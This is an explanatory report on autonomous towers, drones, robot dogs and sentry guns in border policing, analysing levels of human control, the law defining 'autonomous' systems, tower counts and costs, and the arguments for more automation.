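# Autonomous robots and drones in border policing: human control, detention and the use of force

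## Border robots and the stages of human control

A border robot is a machine that senses people at or near a border and acts on what it senses, by moving, tracking, alerting, warning or using force. Drones, patrol vehicles and gun mounts with their own sensors are border robots, as are fixed towers that steer their own cameras. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early Human Rights Watch report on armed robots, uses a working definition of a robot that also covers these towers, describing it as a machine with the power to sense and to act according to its programming.

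Border police have watched through cameras and ground sensors for decades, but using software to do the watching is newer. Defense One (2026) reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous equipment to reduce the number of staff who monitor its surveillance systems. In June 2026, FedScoop reported a $71 million CBP order for towers that can track hundreds of targets at once. Some states have also installed guns with sensors that detect people at a distance, in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas and along Israel's border with Gaza. At the time of Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a legal study of such systems, a person still had to unlock the weapon or pull the trigger.

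Much of the vocabulary for these machines comes from the debate about weapons of war. It works well enough for border policing, but wartime permissions to use force mostly do not apply there. The laws of war let soldiers attack enemy fighters because those fighters belong to the enemy force. Policing a border in peacetime falls under human rights law, which, as Brehm stresses, requires officers to have a reason to use force against the particular person.

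### What border police do, in order

In its *Privacy Impact Assessment for CBP License Plate Reader Technology* (2017), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, describes the agency's surveillance as an aid to "detecting, identifying, apprehending, and removing" people who enter illegally. It used the same four verbs for an earlier surveillance project in its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the SBInet Program* (2007). The list omits two steps that matter for automation. Someone has to decide whether a person in the desert calls for any response, and someone or something has to intercept that person. Adding those steps, and leaving removal to a later stage of the immigration process, gives this sequence: detect, identify, decide, intercept, hold, use force.

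Detection means noticing that something is moving, and identification, at this stage, means classifying it. A representative of GDIT, the contractor for CBP's new towers, told Defense One that its supplier had trained the software on what agents have met along the border: a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, a person with a backpack that might hold contraband. Software can do both steps without help, but it only produces a category, and an officer needs to know much more. A thermal image of someone walking does not show the person's nationality, whether they want to ask for asylum, or whether they live on the next ranch.

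The decision may be to send agents, send a drone for a closer look, call an ambulance or do nothing. A programmer can reduce any of these choices to a rule, so a machine can also decide, but only in the limited sense that it applies the rule without human supervision.

Interception, officially called interdiction, means stopping a person, vehicle or boat from crossing or continuing. It is usually the stage at which the people being watched first feel the machine's effect. A drone can follow a group, shine a light on it or order it to halt through a loudspeaker, and a ground vehicle can block a track. Detention means holding a person so that they are not free to leave, from a brief stop to custody. Either can happen without the other. A patrol boat that makes a dinghy turn back has interdicted it but may not have detained anyone. Officers who stop a person on foot and put them in a van have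 done both. Much of the work of detention is physical, such as searching people, giving them water and driving them somewhere, and a machine equipped only with a camera and loudspeaker can do little of it.

Force is last in the list but can be used at any point from interception onwards. Two rules limit both force and detention. Under the rule of necessity, either is lawful only if nothing milder would achieve a lawful aim. Under the rule of proportionality, the harm done must not outweigh that aim. Suppose an agent shoots at an unarmed man who is running away and threatens nobody. If a second agent could have caught him, the shot was unnecessary. Even if nobody could have caught him, it was disproportionate, because a bullet wound is far graver than an unlawful crossing. According to Brehm, the European Convention on Human Rights requires force to be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate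 to an aim such as a lawful arrest or the defence of a person from unlawful violence. To apply either rule, an officer has to compare one act with the others available at that moment, which is a different kind of task from labelling an object.

### Ten levels and three loops

Engineers worked out how to grade the handover of control from person to machine while studying undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of these vehicles, in particular their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, cameras could not see through murky water, and remote arms were slow and clumsy compared with a human hand. Researchers therefore gave part of the job to a computer, which could run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitored it, occasionally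 intervened, or reprogrammed it. They called this supervisory control. With one system at MIT, an operator could teach an arm, step by step, to unscrew a nut and put it in a box. The operator could then start the whole sequence with a single button and interrupt it by pressing stop or pulling on the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank's lasting contribution was a ten-level scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. The later debate on armed robots began with a simpler scheme. *Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command, human-on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input.

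The same terms apply to any step of border policing, armed or not. With a human in the loop ("man in the loop" in older texts), the machine cannot take a step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine takes the step on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With full autonomy, the machine takes the step without a person's approval, and no one is in a position to stop it in time.

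The words "in time" reflect Human Rights Watch's decision to count a weapon as fully autonomous if it has a supervisor on paper but the supervision is too limited to matter. The US Defense Department classifies weapons differently. It calls the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", but, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. So a machine that an official calls autonomous may or may not have a human supervisor.

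Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, drew on the engineers' research to set out five levels of human control over weapons. He described them at length in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and briefly, for diplomats at the United Nations, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, the program lists targets and a person chooses one. At level 3, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it. At level 5, no person is involved. Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, would accept level 2 if the operator has time to deliberate on each target, and rejects the rest.

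The phrase "human in the loop" covers both a person who finds a target unaided and a person who presses "approve" for a target that software has found. Sharkey thinks the second arrangement is unacceptable because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A government's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore doesn't rule out that arrangement.

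Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's scheme but made a small change at level 4. They replaced the restricted time to veto with a supervisor who can override the program's choices and abort the attack. The change matters because the supervisor no longer has to step in before the action starts and within a time limit, but can abort it after it has begun if it can still be stopped.

The two scales and the loop terms line up roughly as follows, with the ten levels in shortened form.

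| Sheridan and Verplank's level | What the computer does | Stage | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Direct control | 1 |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a few of them | Direct control, with advice | 2 |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and, at level 5, carries it out once the person approves | Human in the loop | 3 |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Human on the loop | 4 |
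| 7–9 | Acts, and tells the person afterwards always, on request, or only under conditions in its program | Full autonomy, unless the person can still stop the action | 5 |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Full autonomy | 5 |

### Why one label for a whole machine misleads

Each row of the table suits a single step, and applying one to an entire machine causes problems. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Sheridan proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

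An autonomous surveillance tower uses software to find moving objects, label them as person, animal or vehicle, and alert agents. It has full autonomy in the first two functions, detecting and labeling, because nobody approves each result. It has none in the last two, because agents choose whether to respond and drive out themselves. Vendors who call the tower autonomous and officials who say that people make the decisions are therefore each right about half of the process. An ordinary camera tower automates less, and specialists watch the video feeds and do the analysis themselves. CBP has struggled to staff that job on the Canadian border, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors.

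How many of the four functions a robot performs by itself also depends on the task. The autonomous tower performs all four when it turns its camera to keep a walker in view, but only two in the larger task of intercepting the walker.

Even this finer grading can flatter the human share. An agent may hold the whole of "choosing an action" and still add little, if everything she knows about the scene reached her through the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on this with information theory. Their measure is a ratio:

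R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is everything the machine sensed, computed and recommended, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the machine's whole state, and the denominator is the uncertainty without that knowledge. The human share R is 0 if the machine's state fixes the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

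In an invented example, a tower raises an alert for half of the objects it examines, and the agent sends a patrol for 95% of the alerts and 5% of the other objects. The outcome carries 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.29 bits remain once the alert is known, so the agent's share is 29%. If she follows the tower 99 times in 100, her share falls to 8%. Because of results like these, Douer and Meyer called broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading. The measure ignores whether the difference a person makes is good, so an agent who disregarded the alerts and tossed a coin would score 100%. It also leaves out time, which is what separates the stages of control in practice.

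### A night crossing

In a hypothetical case, six people are walking north across open desert at two in the morning. A car is waiting for them at a road two kilometres ahead, which they will reach in half an hour (1,800 seconds) at four kilometres an hour. A tower with a thermal camera has them in range. A drone with a searchlight and a loudspeaker sits beside the tower, two minutes' flight from the group. One agent is on duty at a console some way off. The example follows one step, in which the drone flies out and orders the group to stop and sit down.

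Under direct control, the tower only supplies pictures. The agent notices six pale shapes, zooms in, judges that they are people, launches the drone, steers it and speaks the order herself. She has no deadline for objecting, since nothing happens unless she acts, but if the flight takes 120 seconds, she has up to 1,680 seconds to think before the drone would arrive too late. The weakness is that she may be looking at another screen, and then the six people will walk past the tower unnoticed, whether they are smugglers or a family that has run out of water.

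At the approval stage, also called human-in-the-loop, software finds the group, labels it as six persons and proposes using the drone, which requires the agent's approval on her console. She still nominally has 1,680 seconds to decide, but if the towers in her sector send forty alerts an hour, she has ninety seconds for each, with no breaks. She also starts from the software's description of the scene. If one of the six carries a long stick and the label reads "person with rifle", she still makes the decision, but on the premise that the group is armed.

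Under supervision with a veto, the agent's silence lets the drone launch instead of keeping it on the ground. The software selects the group, decides to send the drone and starts a twenty-second countdown. The drone takes off unless the agent presses cancel. She can also call it back during the flight, which gives her 140 seconds in all before the loudspeaker sounds. The first twenty seconds are Sharkey's veto, and the rest is closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's abort. After that, recalling the drone is too late, because the group has already sat down or scattered into the dark.

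Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that human control is only meaningful when the person has time to decide and to become aware of the context. Twenty seconds is probably enough to see that a "person" is a cow, but probably too short to work out whether one of the six is injured, or whether a light and a shouted order will make them run. Alerts also come in bunches, and three simultaneous countdowns leave under seven seconds for each.

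Under full autonomy, the agent has no countdown in which to object. When the conditions in the software are met, the drone flies, gives the order and sends her a log entry. By Human Rights Watch's reasoning, the previous arrangement would also count as full autonomy on a busy night if the agent faced more countdowns than she could look at.

People still have some part in the decision. Weeks earlier, someone wrote the conditions: three or more people, moving north, between dusk and dawn, inside a given box on the map. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. The planners can deliberate for as long as they like, but they have never seen the group they are deciding about. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, defends such arrangements for military systems, arguing that limits on where and against what a machine may operate can keep control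 and responsibility clear even when nobody is watching at the time.

How far that argument applies depends on how much the instructions leave for the machine to decide. In van Diggelen and colleagues' example, a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is much harder to describe that way, and they concede that nobody can draw a sharp boundary between the two. An instruction such as "Fly to this map square at two o'clock and switch on the light" is close to the torpedo case, while "Stop anyone who moves like a smuggler" leaves the software to decide who fits that description.

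The stage of human control can also change from one step to the next within a single night. An agency might let the drone take off by itself, require approval for the spoken order, and keep any use of force under an officer's direct control. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend a similar approach for weapons, in which the required level of control depends on the mission, the place and the task. Brehm argues that outside the conduct of hostilities, as in policing, a person must be actively and personally engaged in every use of force. An agent who merely fails to cancel the use of force would hardly meet that standard.

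This half hour in the desert raises most of the disputed questions about border robots. People disagree about whether one agent with a screen full of alerts can catch a machine's mistakes or will mostly approve them, and whether a drone that hovers over six people and orders them to sit has detained them before any officer arrives. Some think software could one day weigh necessity and proportionality well enough to decide on using force, while others think only a person may make that decision, however good the software becomes. People also disagree about whether towers and drones bring rescuers to people who would otherwise die of thirst, or push walkers onto more dangerous routes. And if the order to halt makes someone run off a cliff, it is unclear who should be held responsible: the agent who let the countdown run, the official who wrote the conditions, or the company that trained the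 software.

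## Machines now at borders and what they decide

Hundreds of surveillance towers already stand along US borders. Drones that take off when a tower sends an alert are still an idea, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has asked companies for information about them. Ground robots have reached the stage of trials and contracts. Guns with sensors stand on frontiers between armed enemies, where soldiers operate them rather than border police.

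### Surveillance towers

CBP made the autonomous surveillance tower an official Border Patrol programme in 2020. According to *CBP’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Declared A Program Of Record*, the agency's announcement as reprinted by SM Corridor News, the tower's radar scans the ground for movement. A camera then turns to whatever the radar has found, and algorithms examine the picture for "items of interest", such as people or vehicles. Agents then receive an alert. According to Construction Dive's summary of the announcement, they can make the final decision about what the object is and whether it poses a threat.

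Everything up to the alert therefore runs at full autonomy, and agents choose the response. But agents make the final determination only about objects that trigger an alert. If the software mistakes a crouching man for a calf, it sends no alert, and no agent gets to decide whether to go after him. Nobody sees the mistake, which could let a smuggler through or leave a lost walker who has no water without help.

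Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told reporters for The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* that for more than twenty years ground sensors were supposed to point a tower's camera in the right direction, but that this never seemed to work. Anduril, a defence company, then introduced towers with software that pointed the camera and recognised and followed what appeared in view. CBP tested five near San Diego in 2019, and by September 2024 the company had installed its 300th, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024).

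According to Defense Daily, these towers have a range of 1.5 miles (2.4 kilometres) for a person and more than 2.5 miles for a vehicle. Competitors are adding sensors and computing power. GDIT's model, unveiled in March 2026, has longer-range cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and can recognise images on the spot (Washington Technology, *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, 2026). Buried fibre-optic cables can also sense movement and send the data to software for analysis (Santana, *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale*, 2026).

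CBP wants to rely less on people to monitor the border. In January 2024 it told contractors that too many crossings went undetected because agents spent long shifts in front of computers. The Markup reported that one of CBP's slides showed a ground sensor alerting a tower, which identified, classified and tracked the object before handing it over to people. Operators would only "periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance". At the time, one of the twelve components in CBP's surveillance command centre was autonomous, and by The Markup's count the plan would raise that to nine.

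Periodic monitoring is a weaker form of control than keeping a human on the loop. An agent who checks the software only from time to time may discover in the morning that it has been labelling ranch hands as armed, too late to correct a label that a colleague acted on overnight. The plan still left apprehending, transporting and detaining people to agents, and CBP wanted to free more of them from their screens to do this work.

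DHS does not class the towers as a use of AI that affects people's rights, a category that required extra safeguards under the 2024 rules. Its reasons have varied. The Marshall Project (2026) reported the view that the towers only detect and do not use biometrics to identify individuals. In an earlier inventory of its AI systems, DHS said it excluded a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles because an agent checks the output before making a decision. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objects that the tool's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents stopping and detaining people.

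The test in the 2024 rules was whether the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights. The objection looks right for the decision to send a patrol, since an agent sent to a location because a tower reported a person there has little other reason to go. DHS has a better case on the arrest, which should rest on what the agent finds on arrival.

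### What US law means by "autonomous"

In July 2025, U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) defined "autonomous" in law and gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology. CBP may not spend any of that money on surveillance towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has tested the towers and accepted that they "deliver autonomous capabilities".

Under the definition, a system must be designed to use AI or similar software that can "accurately" detect, identify, classify and track objects of interest in real time. It must also be able to make "operational adjustments" without "the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or ...".

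Most of this concerns acquiring and analysing information, the first two of the four functions that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan distinguished. None of it requires a machine to choose a response or stop anyone. A tower can therefore legally count as autonomous even when agents make every decision to intercept.

The definition also barely addresses supervision. It requires only that the system can manage without continuous command, so it covers a tower whose operator watches and can intervene as well as one that nobody watches. Like the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system", it includes both human-on-the-loop and fully autonomous machines. The section does not define "operational adjustments" either. Turning a camera to follow a walker is plainly one, and launching a drone to follow him, which would bring the machine much closer to him, might be another.

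Congress set no numerical standard for "accurately", such as a maximum rate of false alarms or missed people, and left the test to CBP. CBP Commissioner Rodney Scott told lawmakers in 2026 that agents and third-party validators take part in the testing, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*.

Only vendors that passed the test could sell towers. When the law took effect, Anduril was the only approved vendor, a CBP spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept (*Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril*, 2025). Less than a year later, in April 2026, GDIT's towers also gained certification (Intelligence Community News, *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*). Scott told the 2026 hearing that four vendors had passed and that a second round of tests was a month or two away.

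In June 2026 the U.S. Congress repeated the restriction and the definition word for word in the *Secure America Act* (2026), which added $3.45 billion for border technology. Both that sum and the earlier one pay for cargo scanners, aircraft and the biometric system that records travellers entering and leaving the country, as well as for towers.

### How many towers, and at what price

Published counts of CBP's towers differ, partly because GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June, gives the number in the field as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The first figure is almost certainly correct. GAO uses it twice, and 803 existing towers plus 1,497 new ones make the 2,300 that CBP expects to have by March 2034. The 830 figure spread because EFF used it in its own account of the plan.

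Not all 803 towers are autonomous. They include Anduril's towers and three older types, among them remote video towers designed for people to monitor the footage. CBP is fitting older towers with new radars, cameras and power supplies so that they qualify as autonomous. Washington Technology reported a plan to upgrade 148 towers with AI in 2026 and add 50 new ones. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 includes $96.6 million towards a network of 890 autonomous towers, 95 of them new.

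These plans have grown quickly. In March 2024 The Markup estimated that there were 459 towers on the border with Mexico and gave a target of 1,000 by 2034. That target covered one border, whereas GAO's covers all of them, so the two are not directly comparable. Most of the recent growth is in a new area, with 1,497 additional long-range towers planned for coasts and waters. The restriction in the 2025 law mentions only the southwest and northern borders, so it seems not to cover most of these towers, although CBP intends them to be autonomous anyway.

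The cost of the 2,300 towers is less clear. GAO reports that CBP expects the tower programme to receive about $1 billion from the 2025 law, not the $1.4 billion that has also circulated, but that amount is not an estimate of the total cost. In August 2024 DHS approved up to 42 towers for $34 million, or roughly $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 new towers would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding upgrades to old towers and any repairs, and long-range models may cost more. CBP officials told GAO that they would need more money than planned to keep running even the towers funded through 2028.

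At the time of GAO's review, the programme had been operating since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets a programme's goals for cost, schedule and performance. It had three key performance requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission. The older towers met all three, and testing for future towers had not begun. None of the requirements covers labelling objects correctly, though the 2025 law included identifying and classifying in its definition of an autonomous tower.

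In 2011 Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, cancelled a "virtual wall" of radars, sensors and cameras that was late, over budget and technically faulty. Josh Sewell, of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Santana that he wanted a more "robust evaluation" of the new equipment to avoid a repeat. CBP is relying heavily on that equipment, and plans to use ground sensors and towers instead of a wall along about 535 miles of the border with Mexico where rugged ground already obstructs travel.

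### Drones that wait for an alert

The Border Patrol's small drones have so far needed many people. On the drone manufacturer Skydio's page *How U.S. Border Patrol is improving safety with security drones*, a Border Patrol official put the fleet at about 500 aircraft with 2,000 trained operators, or four per drone. *Texas National Guard Drone Teams Support Border Partners, Strengthen Guard Readiness* (Sherman, 2026) describes a typical call, in which people noticed movement, judged that it mattered and asked for a drone. A homeowner near the Rio Grande reported two people moving through thick brush in the dark. Border Patrol agents searched, and a radio request for help from the air reached a National Guard drone team.

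CBP is now considering a system that could take over each of those steps. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records that the agency published on 6 November 2026. Drones would wait in docking stations, and an alert from a tower, a ground sensor or another system would launch one within five minutes, with a goal of three. Its software could detect, identify and track several targets by day or night, work out their positions and point its camera at them before alerting agents. The drone would send live video to agents in the field, then return to its dock to recharge.

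CBP is researching what companies can offer and has not decided to buy or deploy these drones. It may use the companies' answers to plan a purchase, and may ask some of them for a demonstration first.

The difference between five minutes and three matters more for vehicles than for people on foot. Someone walking at four kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in five minutes and 200 metres in three, and a drone can easily find them in either case. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes and three in three. A tight deadline also leaves an agent less time to approve each flight, especially if she is handling other alerts, so it affects the stage at which humans exercise control.

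Where the launch would fall on the scale depends on whether the design gives the agent at the console a real chance to cancel the flight or call it back. The table compares the two machines step by step, using Rahman's description of the drone.

| Step | Autonomous tower | Docked drone (not yet bought) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice movement | Full autonomy, by radar | Full autonomy, by a tower or sensor elsewhere |
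| Get a closer look | Full autonomy; the camera turns | Human on the loop or full autonomy; the drone flies out |
| Label the object | Full autonomy; an agent reviews the alert | Full autonomy; an agent reviews the alert |
| Follow it | Full autonomy within range | Full autonomy, unless an agent can redirect the flight |
| Decide to intercept | Direct control, with advice | Direct control, with advice |
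| Stop or hold people | Agents only | Agents only |

The tower and the docked drone differ mainly in the second row. When a tower mistakes a rancher for a smuggler, it turns its camera toward him, and he may never know. A docked drone acting on the same mistake flies over him. It gets a better view than the tower had, so it may correct the label, but only after it has already flown there.

Rahman describes no way for the drone to stop anyone. Companies have separately promoted drones with stun weapons for border work, which would add the use of force to what border drones can do.

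### Robot dogs, swarms and humanoids

In 2022 the research arm of DHS announced that it had been testing a four-legged robot with Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company. Soldier Systems' *Robot Dogs Take Another Step Towards Deployment at the Border*, a reprint of the department's article, presents the robot as a way to extend what CBP staff can do and keep them safer in harsh terrain. CBS News' *U.S. tests "robot dogs" to patrol southern border* reports that the robot weighed 100 pounds (45 kilograms) and could manage stairs, steep hills and broken ground.

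The robot can navigate by itself or follow an operator's controls, and it can carry thermal and night-vision cameras, Government Fleet reported. It shows that a machine's movement is a poor guide to its authority. Even when the robot walks by itself, it sends video to human operators, who interpret it and decide whether to act. The tower, by contrast, is fixed in place but selects which moving shapes to report to agents.

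DHS called the trials successful and said the work would continue. Axios' *Robo dogs and AI inspectors might be coming to the border* (2023) still listed the robot among technologies under development in December 2023. It is unclear whether the robot has since gone on regular patrol.

The European Union funded a more ambitious research project, ROBORDER, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and cost about 8.9 million euros. It aimed to build a "fully-functional autonomous border surveillance system", according to *Intelligent robots for border protection*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The system would combine fixed border radars with aircraft, boats, underwater craft and ground vehicles that worked alone or in swarms. Software would look for signs of crime and dangerous incidents and report them to a command centre, giving operators an overview of the situation "at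 a glance".

The same entry describes the system as supporting those operators' decisions. So "autonomous" again refers to searching and analysing, and people still choose the response. But one operator can't steer a swarm of a dozen craft, so she would set an area and a task and leave the machines to divide the work. In van Diggelen and colleagues' terms, more of her control would become prior control. She might be able to recall the whole swarm, but she would know little about why one boat had turned to follow a particular dinghy.

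The EU funded ROBORDER as an "innovation action", a type of grant for prototypes, tests and demonstrations rather than for equipping a border force. The project's demonstrations could show that different kinds of robots and sensors worked together under prepared conditions, but not that they could patrol a real border for months in bad weather. Officials have kept much of the evaluation secret, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the system worked as promised.

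The newest machines are humanoids. In November 2025 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, to supply its Walker S2 robots to a centre in Fangchenggang, a city on the border with Vietnam. The robots were to guide travellers, help manage queues, patrol and move goods at official crossings. These tasks involve assistance and logistics as well as guarding. Travellers at a crossing expect to deal with officials, and a human officer is nearby if a robot makes a mistake. The announcement is good evidence of a sale, but it does not show that a robot has inspected or detained anyone.

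### Guns on military frontiers

The machines so far watch, follow and report. The best-known border robot that can shoot is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for South Korea's side of the Demilitarized Zone. Jean Kumagai described it in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007. Its cameras detect an approaching person, and it can demand a password. If the answer is wrong, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or aim a machine gun.

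Accounts conflict on whether the robot could fire on its own. A Samsung engineer told Kumagai that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but Kumagai also reported that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. When the South Korean army tested the guns in 2010, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically at what they detected.

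Both accounts may be true. The company could have built the mode and removed it, or the army could have received guns without it. According to Brehm, by 2017 a person had to unlock the weapon or pull the trigger. The safest conclusion is that the army used the gun with a human in the loop, and that its makers had at least considered full autonomy. The dispute also shows a weakness in classifying a weapon by its current use. If only a software setting separates a human in the loop from full autonomy, an army can change it quickly without anyone across the border being able to tell.

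Israel's guns on the Gaza fence involve less automation. The Israeli arms company Rafael built the system, called Sentry Tech, which puts machine guns in armoured housings along the barrier. Soldiers in a control room watch camera and sensor feeds. Detection may be partly automatic, but an operator aims and fires the guns remotely.

Israel's border system failed when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley reported in the New York Times that Hamas used drones to disable communication stations and surveillance towers along the border, so officers could no longer watch it through their cameras. Drones also destroyed remotely operated guns. Fighters then broke through the fence at many points.

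The attack showed that Israel had concentrated its defence of the fence in equipment that cheap drones could knock out, with too few soldiers nearby to make up for the loss. Letting the guns fire by themselves when the link to the control room broke would have helped only where the guns survived, and Hamas attacked the guns as well as the link. Any gun that still worked would have had more difficulty telling fighters from unarmed people as the day went on, because unarmed people from Gaza followed the fighters through the gaps.

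Neither frontier is a good model for policing migration. North and South Korea have an armistice but no peace treaty, and their armed forces face each other across a strip that civilians may not enter. Israel built its guns to stop armed attacks from Gaza. An army on either frontier can argue that a person who approaches is probably an enemy, though the argument is weak for a North Korean soldier trying to defect or a farmer near the Gaza fence. The argument fails in the Arizona desert, where most people a tower detects are migrants, smugglers or local residents, and the law Brehm describes requires a reason to use force against each of them.

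Companies and soldiers move between war and border policing more easily than rules carry over from one to the other. Anduril started by selling towers to CBP and now makes self-driving torpedoes, The Intercept reported. Armed forces also use weapons against drones on the US border with Mexico. According to Rahman, US Northern Command said in September 2026 that the military had brought down more than 300 drones linked to illicit activity there that year. Soldiers used an Army laser against eleven of them in less than two weeks. Because a drone has nobody on board, shooting one down raises questions about falling wreckage and mistaken ownership, but not about whether shooting its pilot was justified.

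## The case for more automation

Border agencies mostly argue for machines that watch and follow, and rarely for machines that use force. In its 2025–2029 strategy, the US Border Patrol called for more autonomous surveillance, including "drones, unmanned systems, and AI-driven analytics systems", as Rahman reported. The agency wrote in its 2024–2028 strategy that once software had identified and classified a threat, autonomous technology would let the agency "track threats in near real-time" (quoted in The Intercept, 2025).

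CBP also says that people remain in charge, because agents make what Construction Dive called the "final determination" of whether an item is a threat. In the strategy, however, software labels something a threat before the tracking begins. Supporters can reconcile the two by treating the label as provisional, since following someone with a camera while an agent checks does little harm.

### A "smart wall" for both parties

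Both US parties have long supported the idea of guarding the border with technology. Every president since Bill Clinton has pursued it, according to Phippen (2021) in *‘A $10-Million Scarecrow’*. Two members of Congress from Texas, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Henry Cuellar, proposed a bill to secure the southern border with technology for half a million dollars a mile, compared with $20 million a mile for Donald Trump's wall. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, advised them.

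The bill never left its subcommittee, but politicians in both parties took up the idea. When Trump shut down the government in late 2018 to get money for his wall, Democrats asked for border technology instead. When he ended the shutdown, Trump said that his walls were "smart walls" too. James Clyburn, a senior House Democrat, wrote that only a smart wall could lead to border practices that "advance justice and mercy everywhere". On his first day as president, Joe Biden released an immigration bill with a section on smart technology at the southern border.

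Those Democrats wanted technology as a cheaper and more humane alternative to a physical wall. Under the second Trump administration, the same phrase covers both the technology and the wall. ABC News' *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (2026) describes steel fencing 30 feet (9 metres) high, combined with sensors, cameras and towers. The two parties agree on buying towers but not on whether towers should replace a fence. The price advantage of towers is also smaller than it looks, because a fence delays climbers even when nobody is nearby, while a tower only detects them and the cost of the agents who respond has to be included.

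### Too much border for the staff

Chad Wolf, acting secretary of homeland security in Trump's first term, writes in the Washington Examiner's *Empower the Border Patrol with the technology it needs* that the United States has 7,500 miles (12,000 kilometres) of borders and fewer than 20,000 Border Patrol agents. If all of them worked forty hours a week and did nothing but patrol, there would be about one on duty for every 1.6 miles at any time. Agents also take leave, train and process the people they arrest, so the real coverage is much thinner. The first premise, that agents cannot watch the whole border in person, is hard to dispute.

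The second premise is that people are poorly suited to watching the border on screens. In 2006 Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, spent $5 million on border cameras whose footage the public could monitor online. Washington Technology reported that traffic to the site fell steadily because miles of empty border are dull to watch. The recent drop in crossings strengthens this point. The Border Patrol made 98,708 apprehensions on the southwest border in fiscal 2026, about five for each of its agents, so someone watching a screen there would usually see nothing happening. CBP Commissioner Rodney Scott told Congress that the smart wall "maximizes the use of our most valuable resource, which is our agents".

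The argument also depends on the alerts saving more time than they waste. With older towers, they often did not. Geoff Boyce, a border researcher at Earlham College, told Phippen that agents had to go out and check each false alarm, and that "nine times out of 10, it was a cow or a hiker". Anduril says that its software learns. When its towers kept raising alerts about cyclists at one spot, engineers spent a week retraining the software and then updated the towers. Earlier systems could not be fixed nearly as quickly, but recognising a bicycle still does not establish whether its rider crossed the border illegally.

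Critics reply that a tower cannot arrest anyone. Washington Technology cites a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that towers in certain places made it harder for agents to catch people, because crossers took detours to avoid the towers. Longer-range towers might cover some of those detours. The staffing argument depends on whether agents mostly miss people because they never see them or because they cannot reach them in time.

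### Dull and dangerous work

CBP calls autonomous towers a "force multiplier", meaning that they let the same number of agents do more. In the 2020 announcement that Corridor News reprinted, the agency said the towers keep agents focused on interdiction "rather than operating surveillance systems". HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers* states that agents do not need to watch screens because the system alerts them with sounds and images. HigherGov's *CBP - Integrated Surveillance Towers (IST)*, which describes the wider tower programme, adds that "agents will be safer since fewer will be needed in the field for surveillance".

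GDIT makes similar promises. Its towers reduce operators' workload and let agents "focus on critical field operations", according to HSToday's *GDIT’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. Its newest model runs on solar power, so nobody has to drive out every few days to refuel a diesel engine.

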